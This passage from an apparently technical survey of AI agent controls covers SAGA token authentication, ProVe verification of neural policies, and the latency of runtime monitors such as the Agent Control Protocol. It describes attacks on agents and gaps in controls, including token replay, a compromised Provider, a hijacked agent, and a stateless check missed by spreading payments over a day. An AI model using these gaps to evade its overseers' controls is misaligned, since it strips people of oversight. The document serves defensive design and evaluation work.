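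5. B attaches the token to every request. A checks that the token belongs to B, hasn't expired and has requests left.

B can repeat step 5 until the token runs out without contacting the Provider again. If another agent steals the token and tries to use it, A rejects it because the token contains B's key. If B gives another agent both the token and its secret keys, that agent can do whatever B could.

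### What the SAGA proof covers

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) include formal models in ProVerif and a similar tool, Verifpal, in the version of their paper presented at NDSS, a security conference. They list three properties as proved: authentication of agent registration, authentication of communication between agents, and secrecy of that communication.

Two models are useful because verifiers contain bugs too. Symbolic Software (2026), which develops Verifpal, corrected several of the tool's wrong results, including four false alarms. It checked one corrected result with Tamarin and another with ProVerif. These errors don't show that anything is wrong with SAGA's proofs.

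The three proved properties don't include expiry or the limit on requests. ProVerif has no clock, so it treats an expiry time like any other value in a message. A proof could show that an attacker can't change that value. Whether A refuses the token after it expires depends on A's code and clock.

Syros and colleagues did test expiry. One of the eight kinds of attack they ran used a token that had expired or run out of requests, and A rejected it. The system also blocked six others, such as impersonating another agent. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token could communicate until the token ran out. The slides count all eight as mitigated, which is fair only if "mitigated" includes limiting the damage.

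The guarantees also assume that the Provider follows the protocol. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, May 2026) shows that a compromised Provider can admit people without checking their identity, hand out extra one-time keys, or silently discard a request to block an agent. These attacks don't contradict the ProVerif result, which covers attackers on the network but not a dishonest Provider.

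Protecting against a dishonest Provider can greatly reduce throughput. In the strongest design that Laws and colleagues tested, several copies of the Provider must agree on each operation, so a minority of compromised copies can't decide it. For the most common requests, this design had about 1 percent of SAGA's throughput. A design that monitors the Provider's logs had about 95 percent, and one in which special agents send test requests had about 85 percent. These two designs detect misbehavior with high probability but don't always prevent it. Accepting weaker protection for higher throughput seems reasonable for an agent that books meetings, but perhaps not for one that moves money.

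### What SAGA costs

Registration takes the Provider about 0.2 seconds per person and another 0.2 seconds per agent, but this happens only once. After that, the main cost is getting tokens. If B sends m requests and each token allows Q of them, Syros and colleagues model the total overhead as:

(round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈m / Q⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of tokens. The cryptography takes 7 milliseconds, so distance usually matters more.

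The overhead estimate covers three tasks, with the two agents in Asia and Europe, the Provider in the western United States, and 10 requests per token. It combines measured cryptography times with round-trip times sampled from existing network measurements.

| Task | Language model time | Ordinary network time | SAGA overhead | SAGA's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 50.0 s | 0.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.32% |
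| Filing an expense report | 26.9 s | 1.3 s | 0.165 s | 0.58% |
| Writing a blog post | 363.6 s | 1.3 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

The overhead is the same in each task, which is consistent with each task using one token. The percentages are small mainly because the language models were slow. If the model in the expense task were ten times faster and nothing else changed, SAGA's share would rise to about 4 percent, but the user would still wait the same extra 0.165 seconds.

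### How long should a token last?

A token that allows more requests spreads the cost of getting it more thinly. But if an attacker takes over B, the token also allows more requests before A stops accepting it. With 0.165 seconds per token, the trade looks like this:

| Requests per token | Average overhead per request | Requests an attacker can make with a new token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 ms | 1 |
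| 10 | 16.5 ms | 10 |
| 100 | 1.65 ms | 100 |

The delay falls unevenly across requests, which the averages don't show. With 10 requests per token, one request in ten waits the full 165 milliseconds for a new token, and the other nine reuse it. The median overhead is therefore close to zero, but the p95 overhead is 165 milliseconds.

An attacker who controls B can also ask the Provider for more keys. If the contact policy allows B 15 keys and each leads to a token for 10 requests, the attacker can make up to 150 requests before anyone has to step in. A's owner can block B at any time, and the Provider will then refuse to give B new keys. Syros and colleagues write that removing an agent from the contact policy also stops it from using its existing token. But the checks in step 5 don't cover the current policy, so A would need some other way to learn of the change.

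A faster agent can do more before a token expires. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a proof by Parakhin that under time-based expiry, the number of unauthorized operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes 10 requests a second could make 36,000 with a one-hour token. Limiting the number of uses caps the total at any speed. SAGA's tokens have both limits, and A rejects a token once it reaches either one.

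Short token lifetimes also put more load on the Provider. Syros and colleagues report that SAGA could serve about 270 million agents with its database split into seven parts, apparently with 24-hour tokens, the longest lifetime they considered. If each agent renews one token per lifetime and capacity falls in proportion to the lifetime, SAGA could serve only about 190,000 agents with one-minute tokens.

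Companies often give tokens fairly long lifetimes. GitLab's agent platform lists five kinds of token that last from one hour to about three days. A reused token is in effect a cached permission, so it can keep working after the reason for granting it no longer applies.

### AIP and AITH

In March 2026, Prakash's *AIP* introduced a system of the same name in which agents pass permissions along a chain of other agents. Chen's AITH, also from 2026, handles delegation using cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Tallam summarizes AITH's results.

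| System | Machine-checked proof | Latency measurement |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Yes: authentication and secrecy, with models in ProVerif and Verifpal | Yes: 7 ms of cryptography per token, plus the trip to the Provider |
| AIP | None reported for the protocol | Yes: 2.35 ms per task in one deployment |
| AITH | Yes: five theorems, checked with Tamarin | None in Tallam's summary |

Agents add signed blocks to an AIP token as they delegate. In Prakash's example, a person authorizes a coordinating agent to search and to send email, with a budget of $5. The coordinator adds a block that allows a research agent only to search, with a budget of $1. The search tool checks every signature in the chain and confirms that no block grants more than the one before it. It can do this without asking a central service to approve the request.

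Prakash measured the overhead in a task where one agent delegated to another, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 10 runs on a single machine, creating, delegating and checking the token took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086 percent. No message crossed a real network. Some AIP identities require the receiver to fetch a document from the sender's website before it can check the signatures, and over a real network that fetch could easily take longer than all the cryptography. This makes the result hard to compare with SAGA's 165 milliseconds, most of which is travel between continents.

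AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, but these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each, so they are little evidence that it would reject other kinds. Prakash notes that AIP inherits the formal security properties of Biscuit, the existing token format it builds on, but this doesn't prove that the protocol around Biscuit is secure.

AIP has the same weakness as the one-message refund protocol. An attacker who copies a token can replay it until it expires, unless something else, such as the encrypted connection, prevents this. Prakash recommends lifetimes under an hour because AIP doesn't yet enforce revocation. The budget doesn't help much because it is a ceiling written into each token, and the receiver doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. The $1,000 refund rule has the same gap.

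According to Tallam, AITH pushes each revocation out to the agents within one second, so an agent doesn't keep its authority until a token expires. Chen verified all five of AITH's security theorems with Tamarin. Tamarin describes a protocol as rules that consume some facts and produce others, so it can represent a permission that disappears once someone uses it. This suits revocation and single-use tokens better than ProVerif's reusable clauses do. But Tamarin often needs more guidance from the user and may fail to finish.

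The one-second figure can't follow from a proof against a Dolev–Yao attacker alone, because that attacker can block the revocation message. It must also depend on the assumption that the network delivers messages promptly. An expiry time needs no revocation message, so it still works when an attacker cuts the agent off, provided the receiver's clock is right.

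## What can ProVe show when the agent is a neural network?

ProVe examines the neural network that chooses the agent's action. The TLA+ and ProVerif models of the refund agent contain no language model. The agent in them can propose anything, and the tools check what happens next.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli built ProVe in 2021 for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards for good results. One of their examples is a small wheeled robot whose network takes 12 inputs (11 laser distances and the direction of the target) and chooses whether to go left, right or straight on. In *Formal verification of neural networks for safety-critical tasks in deep reinforcement learning*, they argue that success rates are a poor guide to safety, because a robot can reach its target almost every time and still do something dangerous on inputs it rarely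 meets.

### Interval analysis by hand

An ordinary test gives the network one input at a time. Interval analysis gives it a whole range of inputs and works out bounds on the result:

1. Take the input ranges from the rule, such as "obstacle within 7 centimeters on the right, nothing close elsewhere".
2. Work out the lowest and highest value each node can have, layer by layer. A negative weight swaps the two bounds.
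3. Compare the outputs. If the highest possible score for "right" is below the lowest possible score for "left", the robot never turns right in that range.
4. If the scores overlap, halve one of the input ranges and repeat the process on each half.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024), give a network small enough to work through on paper. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1:

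h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −2x₁ + 3x₂)

y = −h₁ + 7h₂

Suppose y is the score for going straight minus the score for turning left, and the rule forbids turning left. A negative y then breaks the rule. Over the full input range, h₁ lies between 0 and 4 and h₂ between 0 and 3, so y lies between −4 and 21. That doesn't settle the question. Halving both inputs gives four squares:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y | Result |
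|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | −2 to 10.5 | Undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 2 to 21 | Safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 0 to 0.5 | −4 to 2 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 3.5 | 0 to 2 | −3.5 to 13 | Undecided |

Halving again gives 16 squares, of which six are safe, three break the rule everywhere and seven are undecided. The violation rate, which is the share of the input range that breaks the rule, is therefore between 3/16 and 10/16, or 19 and 63 percent. This network is simple enough to solve exactly. The score y is negative when x₂ is less than 9/11 of x₁, so the violation rate is 9/22, or 40.9 percent. That boundary crosses all seven undecided squares, and further splitting would narrow the gap between the two bounds.

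Splitting could go on forever, so ProVe stops at a minimum width, ε. For the wheeled robot, ε was the precision of its laser sensor.

The bounds in this example are exact, but in most networks they are too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores that several nodes depend on the same input. In one example from the ProVe paper, the first bounds are 6 to 56, and splitting one input's range in half narrows them to 8 to 54. Bounds that are too wide can leave a safe region undecided, but they can't make an unsafe region look safe.

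### What the violation rate leaves out

The violation rate gives every input equal weight, so it equals the probability of a violation only if inputs arrive uniformly at random. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli call it an upper bound on the real probability of failure, because in a simple pole-balancing task the violations lay in states the agent rarely reached. The bound may not hold in other tasks. A robot that spends all day in a narrow corridor could encounter inputs that cause violations far more often than their share of the input space suggests.

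*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that ProVe needs the network's weights but no model of the robot's surroundings. This makes ProVe easier to use, but it also limits the result to single decisions. For example, a robot that never turns toward a nearby obstacle might still drive in circles forever.

### Tests on robots and aircraft

For the wheeled robot, the researchers checked three rules, such as going straight when the target is ahead and nothing is in the way. For a robot arm, they checked that a joint at the limit of its range never rotates further, no matter what the other joints do. In both tasks, networks with the same success rate differed greatly in safety. Networks looked safe early in training, probably because they had barely learned to move. Late in training, they became less safe again as they found shorter, riskier paths.

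The clearest figures come from ACAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. The researchers picked six networks that earned the same reward but had different violation rates on two rules, which forbid turning left when another aircraft is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right. They estimated collisions by comparing each network's choices with the correct ones in a set of dangerous situations.

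| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| About 50% | 14.21% |
| About 40% | 9.34% |
| About 30% | 8.22% |
| About 20% | 5.04% |
| About 10% | 3.71% |
| About 5% | 0.72% |

The trend is consistent across the six networks, though they are a small, hand-picked sample. Another network satisfied all 15 of the benchmark's usual rules but still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56 percent. A proof can't make up for a gap in the rules, as with the rule that stopped John from refunding exactly $500.

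ProVe took a total of 1,163 seconds to check those 15 rules, while Neurify, an earlier verifier, took 25,527 seconds. ProVe gains much of its speed by checking many regions in parallel on a graphics processor. Much of the 22-fold difference comes from one rule that took Neurify over five hours. Without that rule, ProVe was about 7.5 times as fast. ProVe was slower than Neurify on four of the simpler rules.

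### From certainty to statistics

Verifiers usually check whether any input breaks a rule. This problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast for every network. Counting the violating inputs is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn a logical formula into a network so that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violations would therefore also be a fast way to count solutions, and counting solutions is the standard example of a #P-complete problem (pronounced "sharp P"). Listing all the safe regions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as this counting problem, because the list would also give the count.

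The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving each input's range once produces four regions for two inputs, 4,096 for 12 and about 4.2 million for 22.

ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper, gives up certainty to avoid this. It takes 3,500 random inputs from a region. If all of them obey the rule, it marks the region as safe. If all of them break the rule, it marks the region as unsafe, and otherwise it splits the region. A region that is less than 99.5 percent safe would pass with a probability below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 42 million. Even over 10,000 regions, the chance of one such mistake stays below 0.1 percent.

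On a two-input network with 64 hidden nodes, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find that 78.5 percent of the inputs were safe. An exact count gave 79.1 percent and took almost four hours. For a navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took about a minute. Plain random sampling estimated the safe share in 0.6 seconds, but it couldn't locate the safe regions.

The tradeoff is that up to 0.5 percent of any "safe" region may be unsafe. That may be acceptable for a robot in an empty warehouse, but it is less reassuring if someone can deliberately choose the robot's inputs.

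### Newer versions, and use during operation

Two successors address speed and scale. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which uses many small decision trees to find larger regions. On an aircraft benchmark, RF-ProVe covered about 90 percent of the target inputs with 15 regions in 0.3 seconds. ε-ProVe needed 122 regions and 0.65 seconds, and an exact method took 6,352 seconds to cover all the target inputs. RF-ProVe was slower than ε-ProVe on two of the other three tasks, but it always needed fewer regions.

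*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) describes RNN-ProVe, a method for networks with memory, whose choices depend on earlier events. It first trains a classifier to recognize which memory states the agent could reach. In one navigation task, it then estimated a violation rate of 13.4 percent in 0.02 seconds, while a slower method gave 13.0 percent after more than 17 minutes. Sampling without the classifier gave 21 percent because it included memory states the agent could never reach. The networks tested were tiny, with 4 to 32 memory units.

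The number of violating regions matters because a runtime control may have to search them. The original ProVe paper proposes checking each input against the known violating regions before the robot arm moves. This search takes longer for a network with a higher violation rate. The arm takes about 0.01 seconds per step, and the search takes less than that when the violation rate is low. At a violation rate of about 12 percent, the search takes 1.02 seconds, which is far too slow.

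*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses offline verification results to decide when a control has to run. The control, a shield that replaces dangerous actions, stays off wherever verification has found the network safe. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) turned the unsafe regions found by ε-ProVe into a layer that corrects a robot's speed and direction. In a small real-world test, collisions fell from 24.9 percent to zero.

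Other methods do more or less of the checking at runtime. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that verifies only a short stretch ahead while the system runs, for cases where checking everything beforehand is infeasible. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a method that, when verification fails, builds the necessary corrections into the network and verifies it again, so the deployed system needs no safety check at runtime.

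### Why this doesn't carry over to the refund agent

A language model's input is text, which has no useful equivalent of a range such as "between 0 and 7 centimeters". *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) identifies this as a basic obstacle to verifying language models. Trying every text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. Exact verifiers also scale poorly to attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, according to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). A company that rents its model over the internet usually doesn't have the weights to verify.

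ε-ProVe relies on sampling, which doesn't require the model's weights, but its statistical guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. Nearly all random token sequences are gibberish, so a guarantee based on them wouldn't cover the messages a customer writes to trick the refund agent.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a partial solution for robots. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also reads the safety sensors and chooses the action. An extended version of ε-ProVe checks only the small network and requires the rule to hold for every list the large model could send, so the result doesn't depend on the large model understanding the scene correctly. A shield covers the inputs that ε-ProVe couldn't certify.

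| Simulated task | Inputs certified safe | Offline checking time | Violations without → with shield | Success without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1,522 s | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2,691 s | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 3,271 s | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

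With the off-the-shelf model, the shield changed about 1 percent of the actions, but the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 percent without it. The verification for the robot test was weaker because it used only 100 samples per region. A region that is 2 percent unsafe would pass such a check about 13 percent of the time.

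This design works because a few sensor readings are enough to tell whether the robot is about to hit something. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet handle rules that require understanding a scene, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table. For the refund agent, the equivalent readings would be the amount, the account and the approval. The gateway checks these directly with ordinary code.

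A ProVe result shows that a particular network chooses well within certain input ranges, and the verification has to be redone if the network is retrained. A proof about the gateway shows that no unapproved refund goes out whatever the model proposes, so it still holds if the model changes, but it doesn't show that the model's proposals are sensible. Because nobody can certify in advance which of the language model's proposals are safe, the gateway has to check every call and can't switch itself off as the robot's shield does.

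## Where does the latency of a verified control come from?

The refund gateway has to check every call, so any delay it causes recurs with every action. Working out a verdict adds very little. Most of the delay comes from looking up the history that the verdict depends on, writing a record of the decision and, for some actions, waiting for a person.

### The time for one step

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, describes an architecture for controlling agents in regulated businesses. It gives the time for one step of an agent as a sum:

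step = model call + check before + tool call + check during + check after

Besanson also estimates the size of each part:

| Part | In the refund example | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The language model proposes a refund | Tens of seconds for a strong model |
| Check before | The gateway compares the amount with the limit | Microseconds to a few milliseconds, or tens of milliseconds if it has to retrieve information |
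| Tool call | The payment service issues the refund | Under a second inside the same program, up to seconds for an outside service |
| Check during | A monitor watches the call and can interrupt it | Grows with the amount of output it has to watch |
| Check after | An auditor compares the account before and after | About the same as the check before |

The checks before and during the tool call can stop the refund, but the check after the call can only stop the next action. Moving a check to after the call doesn't shorten the step, because Besanson's agent can't begin the next step until the check has finished.

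Besanson concludes from these estimates that a check should take roughly no longer than the tool call, and never as long as a model call. This mainly excludes checks that use a second language model to judge whether an action is acceptable. Such a check can double the time for a step, and its answers can vary as unpredictably as the behavior it is supposed to limit. Besanson recommends turning such judgments into a fixed classifier or a set of rules beforehand.

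*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports the latency of both kinds of check. Its fixed checks add less than 10 milliseconds to an average task, while its language-model judge takes 1.2 seconds per call. An average task has two actions that need checking, so judging all of them would add 2.4 seconds. Agent-Sentry calls the judge for only 3.1 percent of these actions, which reduces the average to 0.073 seconds per task. The actions that need the judge are still delayed, so the p99 delay is over a second even though the p95 delay is a few milliseconds. A task with 20 such actions has about a 47 percent chance of at least one call to the judge, if the calls are independent.

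The time the rule allows depends on the tool. In the coding agents that *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured, shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average, while reading or editing a file took less than half a second. A 0.27-second check, like the solver-based one in *VIGIL* (2026), would add about 5 percent to a five-second command but more than 50 percent to a file edit.

The sum leaves out the time lost when a control blocks an action by mistake. A blocked agent usually has to propose something else, which takes another model call. If a control wrongly blocks one action in a hundred and each new proposal takes ten seconds, mistakes add an average of 100 milliseconds per action, probably more than the checks themselves. Besanson therefore suggests telling the model the rules in advance to save time, while still enforcing them. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, shows the agent its policy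 in advance and, after a refusal, the condition that failed.

### Waiting for a person

Besanson treats human approval separately, as a queue. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and one manager can handle μ per hour. In the standard queueing model, the average wait before the manager looks at a request is:

wait = (λ / μ) / (μ − λ)

A manager who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. The average wait is two minutes at 15 requests an hour, eight minutes at 24, and 18 minutes at 27. The wait rises sharply as the manager approaches full capacity, so a slightly stricter approval rule can cause a much longer delay.

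In Besanson's main example, an agent needs approval for any purchase of €50,000 or more. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the control denies the purchase. If the control allowed it by default, purchases would go through without approval whenever the reviewers were busy. With one manager and 27 requests an hour, though, the control would deny many legitimate purchases because nobody had reviewed them in time.

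### A budget for the other checks

Tallam starts from a tighter budget, since the agent actions in that architecture can take as little as 100 milliseconds. Even with 32 policy clauses and up to 16 parties in the chain of delegation, the decision itself hardly uses any of it. Carrying out the decision takes longer:

| Part of the control | Time |
|---|---|
| Reaching the decision | 5–15 microseconds (measured) |
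| Applying a network rule | Under 1 millisecond |
| Issuing a short-lived credential | Tens of milliseconds |
| Checking that the device is secure, from a stored result | Under 1 millisecond |
| Checking the device again | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
| Limiting which data the agent can read | Fast with stored permissions, possibly slow if the control has to classify each record |

Every row below the first is an estimate. A fresh device check could take the whole latency budget of a fast action, but it would be only about 1 percent of a ten-second model call.

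Tallam's latency budget depends on working out data permissions in advance and storing them, and on running the decision software beside the agent. If each decision needed a 5-millisecond trip over the network instead, an action that passed all seven of the architecture's control points would take 35 milliseconds longer.

Tallam also lets some slow checks finish after the action, and the system rolls the action back if a check fails. This might be fine for a draft document but is a poor choice for a bank transfer.

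### A model-checked control: the Agent Control Protocol

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) is one of the few projects to offer both a model-checked design and detailed timings of the code. The protocol gives each request a risk score. A payment starts at 35 points, and using a sensitive resource adds 15. The protocol approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies any that score higher.

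The agent's history can raise the score:

- More than ten requests of the same kind within a minute add 20 points.
- Three earlier requests of the same kind within five minutes add 15.
- Three denials within a day add 15.

After three denials in ten minutes, the agent enters a cooldown, during which the control denies everything it requests.

Fernandez wrote a TLA+ model of these rules with 11 invariants and four temporal properties, which describe whole runs rather than single states. One invariant is that the control denies every request during a cooldown. One temporal property is that an agent that keeps flooding the control eventually receives a denial. With one agent in the model, TLC checked all 15 over 3.1 million distinct states in 47 minutes and found no violations.

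With two agents, TLC visited 4,294,930,695 distinct states in 10.5 hours, and all 11 invariants held in every one. The search stopped before finishing because TLC filled the disk after writing 584 gigabytes of data, so the result is strong evidence but not an exhaustive check. If TLC's fingerprints behave like random numbers, there is about a 39 percent chance in a search of this size that two states shared a fingerprint and TLC skipped one of them.

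The largest two-agent search that visited every state was much smaller, with 27.6 million states and at most six recorded requests instead of 11. TLC reported that a temporal property failed in this search, but it ran out of memory before it could print a counterexample. Fernandez attributes the failure to the limit of six requests, which the two agents used up before either could trigger the flooding rule. This explanation is plausible, but the temporal properties have still passed only with one agent. The model also omits parts of the risk score, and its request counters never expire. Fernandez avoids the phrase "formally verified" and describes the work as model checking under stated limits.

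The hours TLC spends checking the model add no latency to a request, because TLC does not run when a request arrives. The deployed code adds up a few whole numbers to get a score and compares it with two thresholds. On a laptop, this took 739 nanoseconds for an agent with no history and 832 nanoseconds when all three history rules applied. During a cooldown, the control can deny a request without computing the score, and a denial took 78 nanoseconds.

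The benchmark excludes some work that a real deployment needs. The protocol requires signed permissions and a signed record of each decision. Creating an ordinary digital signature took about 25 microseconds and verifying one took 56, so either operation takes far longer than the decision. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers took another 100 to 130 microseconds to create and 81 to verify. The total is still well under a millisecond.

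### What it costs to remember

The nanosecond timings also depend on the agent's history being in the same computer's memory. For each normal decision, the control reads whether a cooldown is active, how many requests the agent has made, how many denials it has received, and how often it has made this kind of request. Fernandez added an artificial delay to each of these four reads and measured how many requests per second ten parallel workers could handle. Dividing ten by that rate gives the average time per request.

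| Delay per read | Total delay for four reads | Requests per second | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | About 920,000 | 0.01 ms |
| 250 μs | 1 ms | About 4,100 | 2.4 ms |
| 1 ms | 4 ms | About 1,600 | 6.3 ms |
| 5 ms | 20 ms | About 470 | 21 ms |

The decision rules were the same in every row. With the longest delay, the decision accounts for about 0.004 percent of the latency, so making it twice as fast would barely reduce the total. The measured times exceed the added delays by one to two milliseconds, perhaps because the laptop's timers are imprecise over such short intervals.

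Searching an agent's past requests can be slow even when they are stored in local memory. Fernandez's test software keeps each agent's requests in a list and searches it for every decision. When all the requests came from one agent, the list kept growing and the control handled about 11,800 requests a second, compared with about 79,800 when the requests were spread over 100 agents. A better index would fix this particular problem.

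Fernandez also tested Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory and that several gateways can share. In this test, 500 agents made 20 requests each:

| State store | Round trips per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Local memory | None | About 376,000 |
| Redis, one operation at a time | 7–8 | About 2,300 |
| Redis, with pipelining | 2 | About 4,200 |

Pipelining means sending several operations together without waiting for each answer. The four reads don't depend on one another, so the control can request them all at once, make its decision and then send all the updates. This made Redis about 1.8 times as fast. Fernandez expects a gain of three to four times in ordinary use, because many requests in this test came from agents in a cooldown and needed fewer updates. But pipelining leaves a gap between reading and writing in which another request can arrive.

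Redis ran on the same laptop as the control, so these figures include almost no network delay. Fernandez estimates that one trip to Redis over a local network takes 0.1 to 1 millisecond, and one query to PostgreSQL, a database that stores its data on disk, 1 to 5 milliseconds. Four PostgreSQL queries in a row would therefore take 4 to 20 milliseconds, which covers most of the range in the delay experiment.

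This is harder in practice than in the TLA+ model, where the control reads the history, decides and records the result in a single step. Fernandez lists consistent, indivisible updates among the assumptions, and the code needs a lock or a database transaction to provide them, as in the refund design. If the state store has several copies, two gateways may read different histories and reach different verdicts. Fernandez therefore says that deployments needing consistent decisions must enforce consistency in the storage itself, which usually means waiting for the copies to agree.

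### Writing the record

Preparing a request and recording the decision can take longer than applying the policy. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, timed these parts separately for a control running on one machine with 256 policies:

| Part | p50 | p95 |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the request to a standard form | 0.42 ms | 1.70 ms |
| Applying the policies | 0.94 ms | 4.35 ms |
| Recording the decision | 0.71 ms | 3.18 ms |
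| Whole decision | 2.24 ms | 9.61 ms |

Applying the policies accounts for less than half of the typical time. The conversion is needed because an agent can write the same request in several ways, for example with the fields in a different order, and the control should treat them all alike.

Latency also depends on where the audit record is written. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports timings for similar checks in a test program and in a real product. Writing an audit record took 39 to 56 microseconds in the test program, which kept everything in memory, and 6.34 milliseconds in the product, which wrote to a database. That is more than 100 times as long. The check for confidential content slowed by an even larger factor, from 5–7 microseconds to 3.68 milliseconds, so the database can't explain the whole difference. Benchmarks of a control in isolation are evidently a poor guide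 to its speed in a product.

### What a control without memory misses

A stateless control, such as the $1,000 refund rule, avoids most of these delays because its decision depends only on the current request. There is no wait for a state store and no contention with other gateways for access to one. Two copies with the same policy also always give the same result for the same request.

Fernandez tested what this leaves out. One agent made 500 payment requests, each with a score of 35, which is low enough for automatic approval. A stateless version of the control used the same scoring code, but every question about history returned zero. It approved all 500. The history-based version responded in stages:

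| Requests | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Approved | Score of 35 |
| 3–10 | Sent to a person | Repetition raised the score to 50 |
| 11–13 | Denied | A high request rate raised it to 70 |
| 14–500 | Denied | Cooldown |

Only two payments went through automatically. The stateless version couldn't do the same with any choice of thresholds, because it treats all 500 identical requests the same way and so approves all of them or none. But Fernandez gave every request the same timestamp, so they all fell within the control's time windows. An agent that spread its payments over a day would have triggered fewer rules or none.

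A stateless policy engine can enforce such limits if other software supplies the history. Fernandez tried this with Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine. Without the history, it approved all ten identical payments, but it denied them correctly once each request included a count of earlier ones. Another program then has to store and update that count, and nothing guarantees that the count and the decision change together. The lookup takes just as long, but the policy engine's benchmark no longer includes it.

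*Sapien* offers evidence from more realistic tasks. Its policies can require, for example, that an agent read an invoice before paying it and that the payment match the invoice amount. The paper compares these policies with a list of permitted tools for each task, assuming that an attacker has already taken over the agent. On AgentDojo, a set of short office, travel and banking tasks, Sapien blocked 93 to 95 percent of attacks and the list blocked 83 to 87 percent. On longer tasks from Toolathlon, another benchmark, Sapien blocked 65 percent and the list blocked 32 percent. Some of this advantage comes from checking the details of each call, which a stateless control can also do.

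The stricter policies modestly reduced the agents' usefulness. Agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents with no policy. Sapien also needs two model calls to write a policy before the work begins.

A control doesn't always have to store its history remotely. Sapien follows a single task, so it can keep the record in the same program as the agent. A daily refund limit needs a state store that all the gateways share, because the customer might come back in another conversation that a different gateway handles.

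### Is the delay negligible?

Many developers of runtime controls say that the latency they add is negligible. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average decision time of 0.198 milliseconds and calls this negligible beside tool calls that take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. AgentWall's evidence is thin, because it has so few test cases that the p95 figure is just the slowest one. Fernandez likewise writes that the check is "not a performance bottleneck in any realistic deployment".

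For one agent waiting on a large language model, the checks usually add little to the total time, even with a slow state store. A 21-millisecond check adds about 0.4 percent to a five-second model call. In the test program of *Persona-Execution Separation*, the checks never took more than 0.008 percent of the total time. If the product's slower checks added 10 milliseconds to a five-second step, their share would be 0.2 percent.

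Model calls don't always take up most of a task's time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that they did in every workload it examined, although tools also took a substantial share in some. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that tools, databases and other software took most of the time across ten applications. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools accounted for 13 to 48 percent. These differences matter little for a control that adds a few milliseconds to a task lasting minutes. The control's latency matters more if developers make the model faster, because its share of the task then rises. A 21-millisecond check is a noticeable delay on an action that takes only 100 milliseconds, the low end of Tallam's range.

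The percentage rises when one model call leads to many actions. Suppose the refund agent writes a short script that looks up 200 orders. At 21 milliseconds each, the checks add 4.2 seconds, about as much as the model call that produced the script. A long chain of actions doesn't raise the percentage by itself, because each action normally has its own model call.

*ActPlane* (2026), a control inside the operating system, shows a milder version of this effect. With 32 rules, it added 1.9 percent to the time taken to replay an agent's work, including pauses for the model. It added 6.5 percent to the time taken to compile the Linux kernel, a job that starts many programs and reads many files without such pauses. No action broke a rule in these tests, so the figures don't include the time needed to handle violations.

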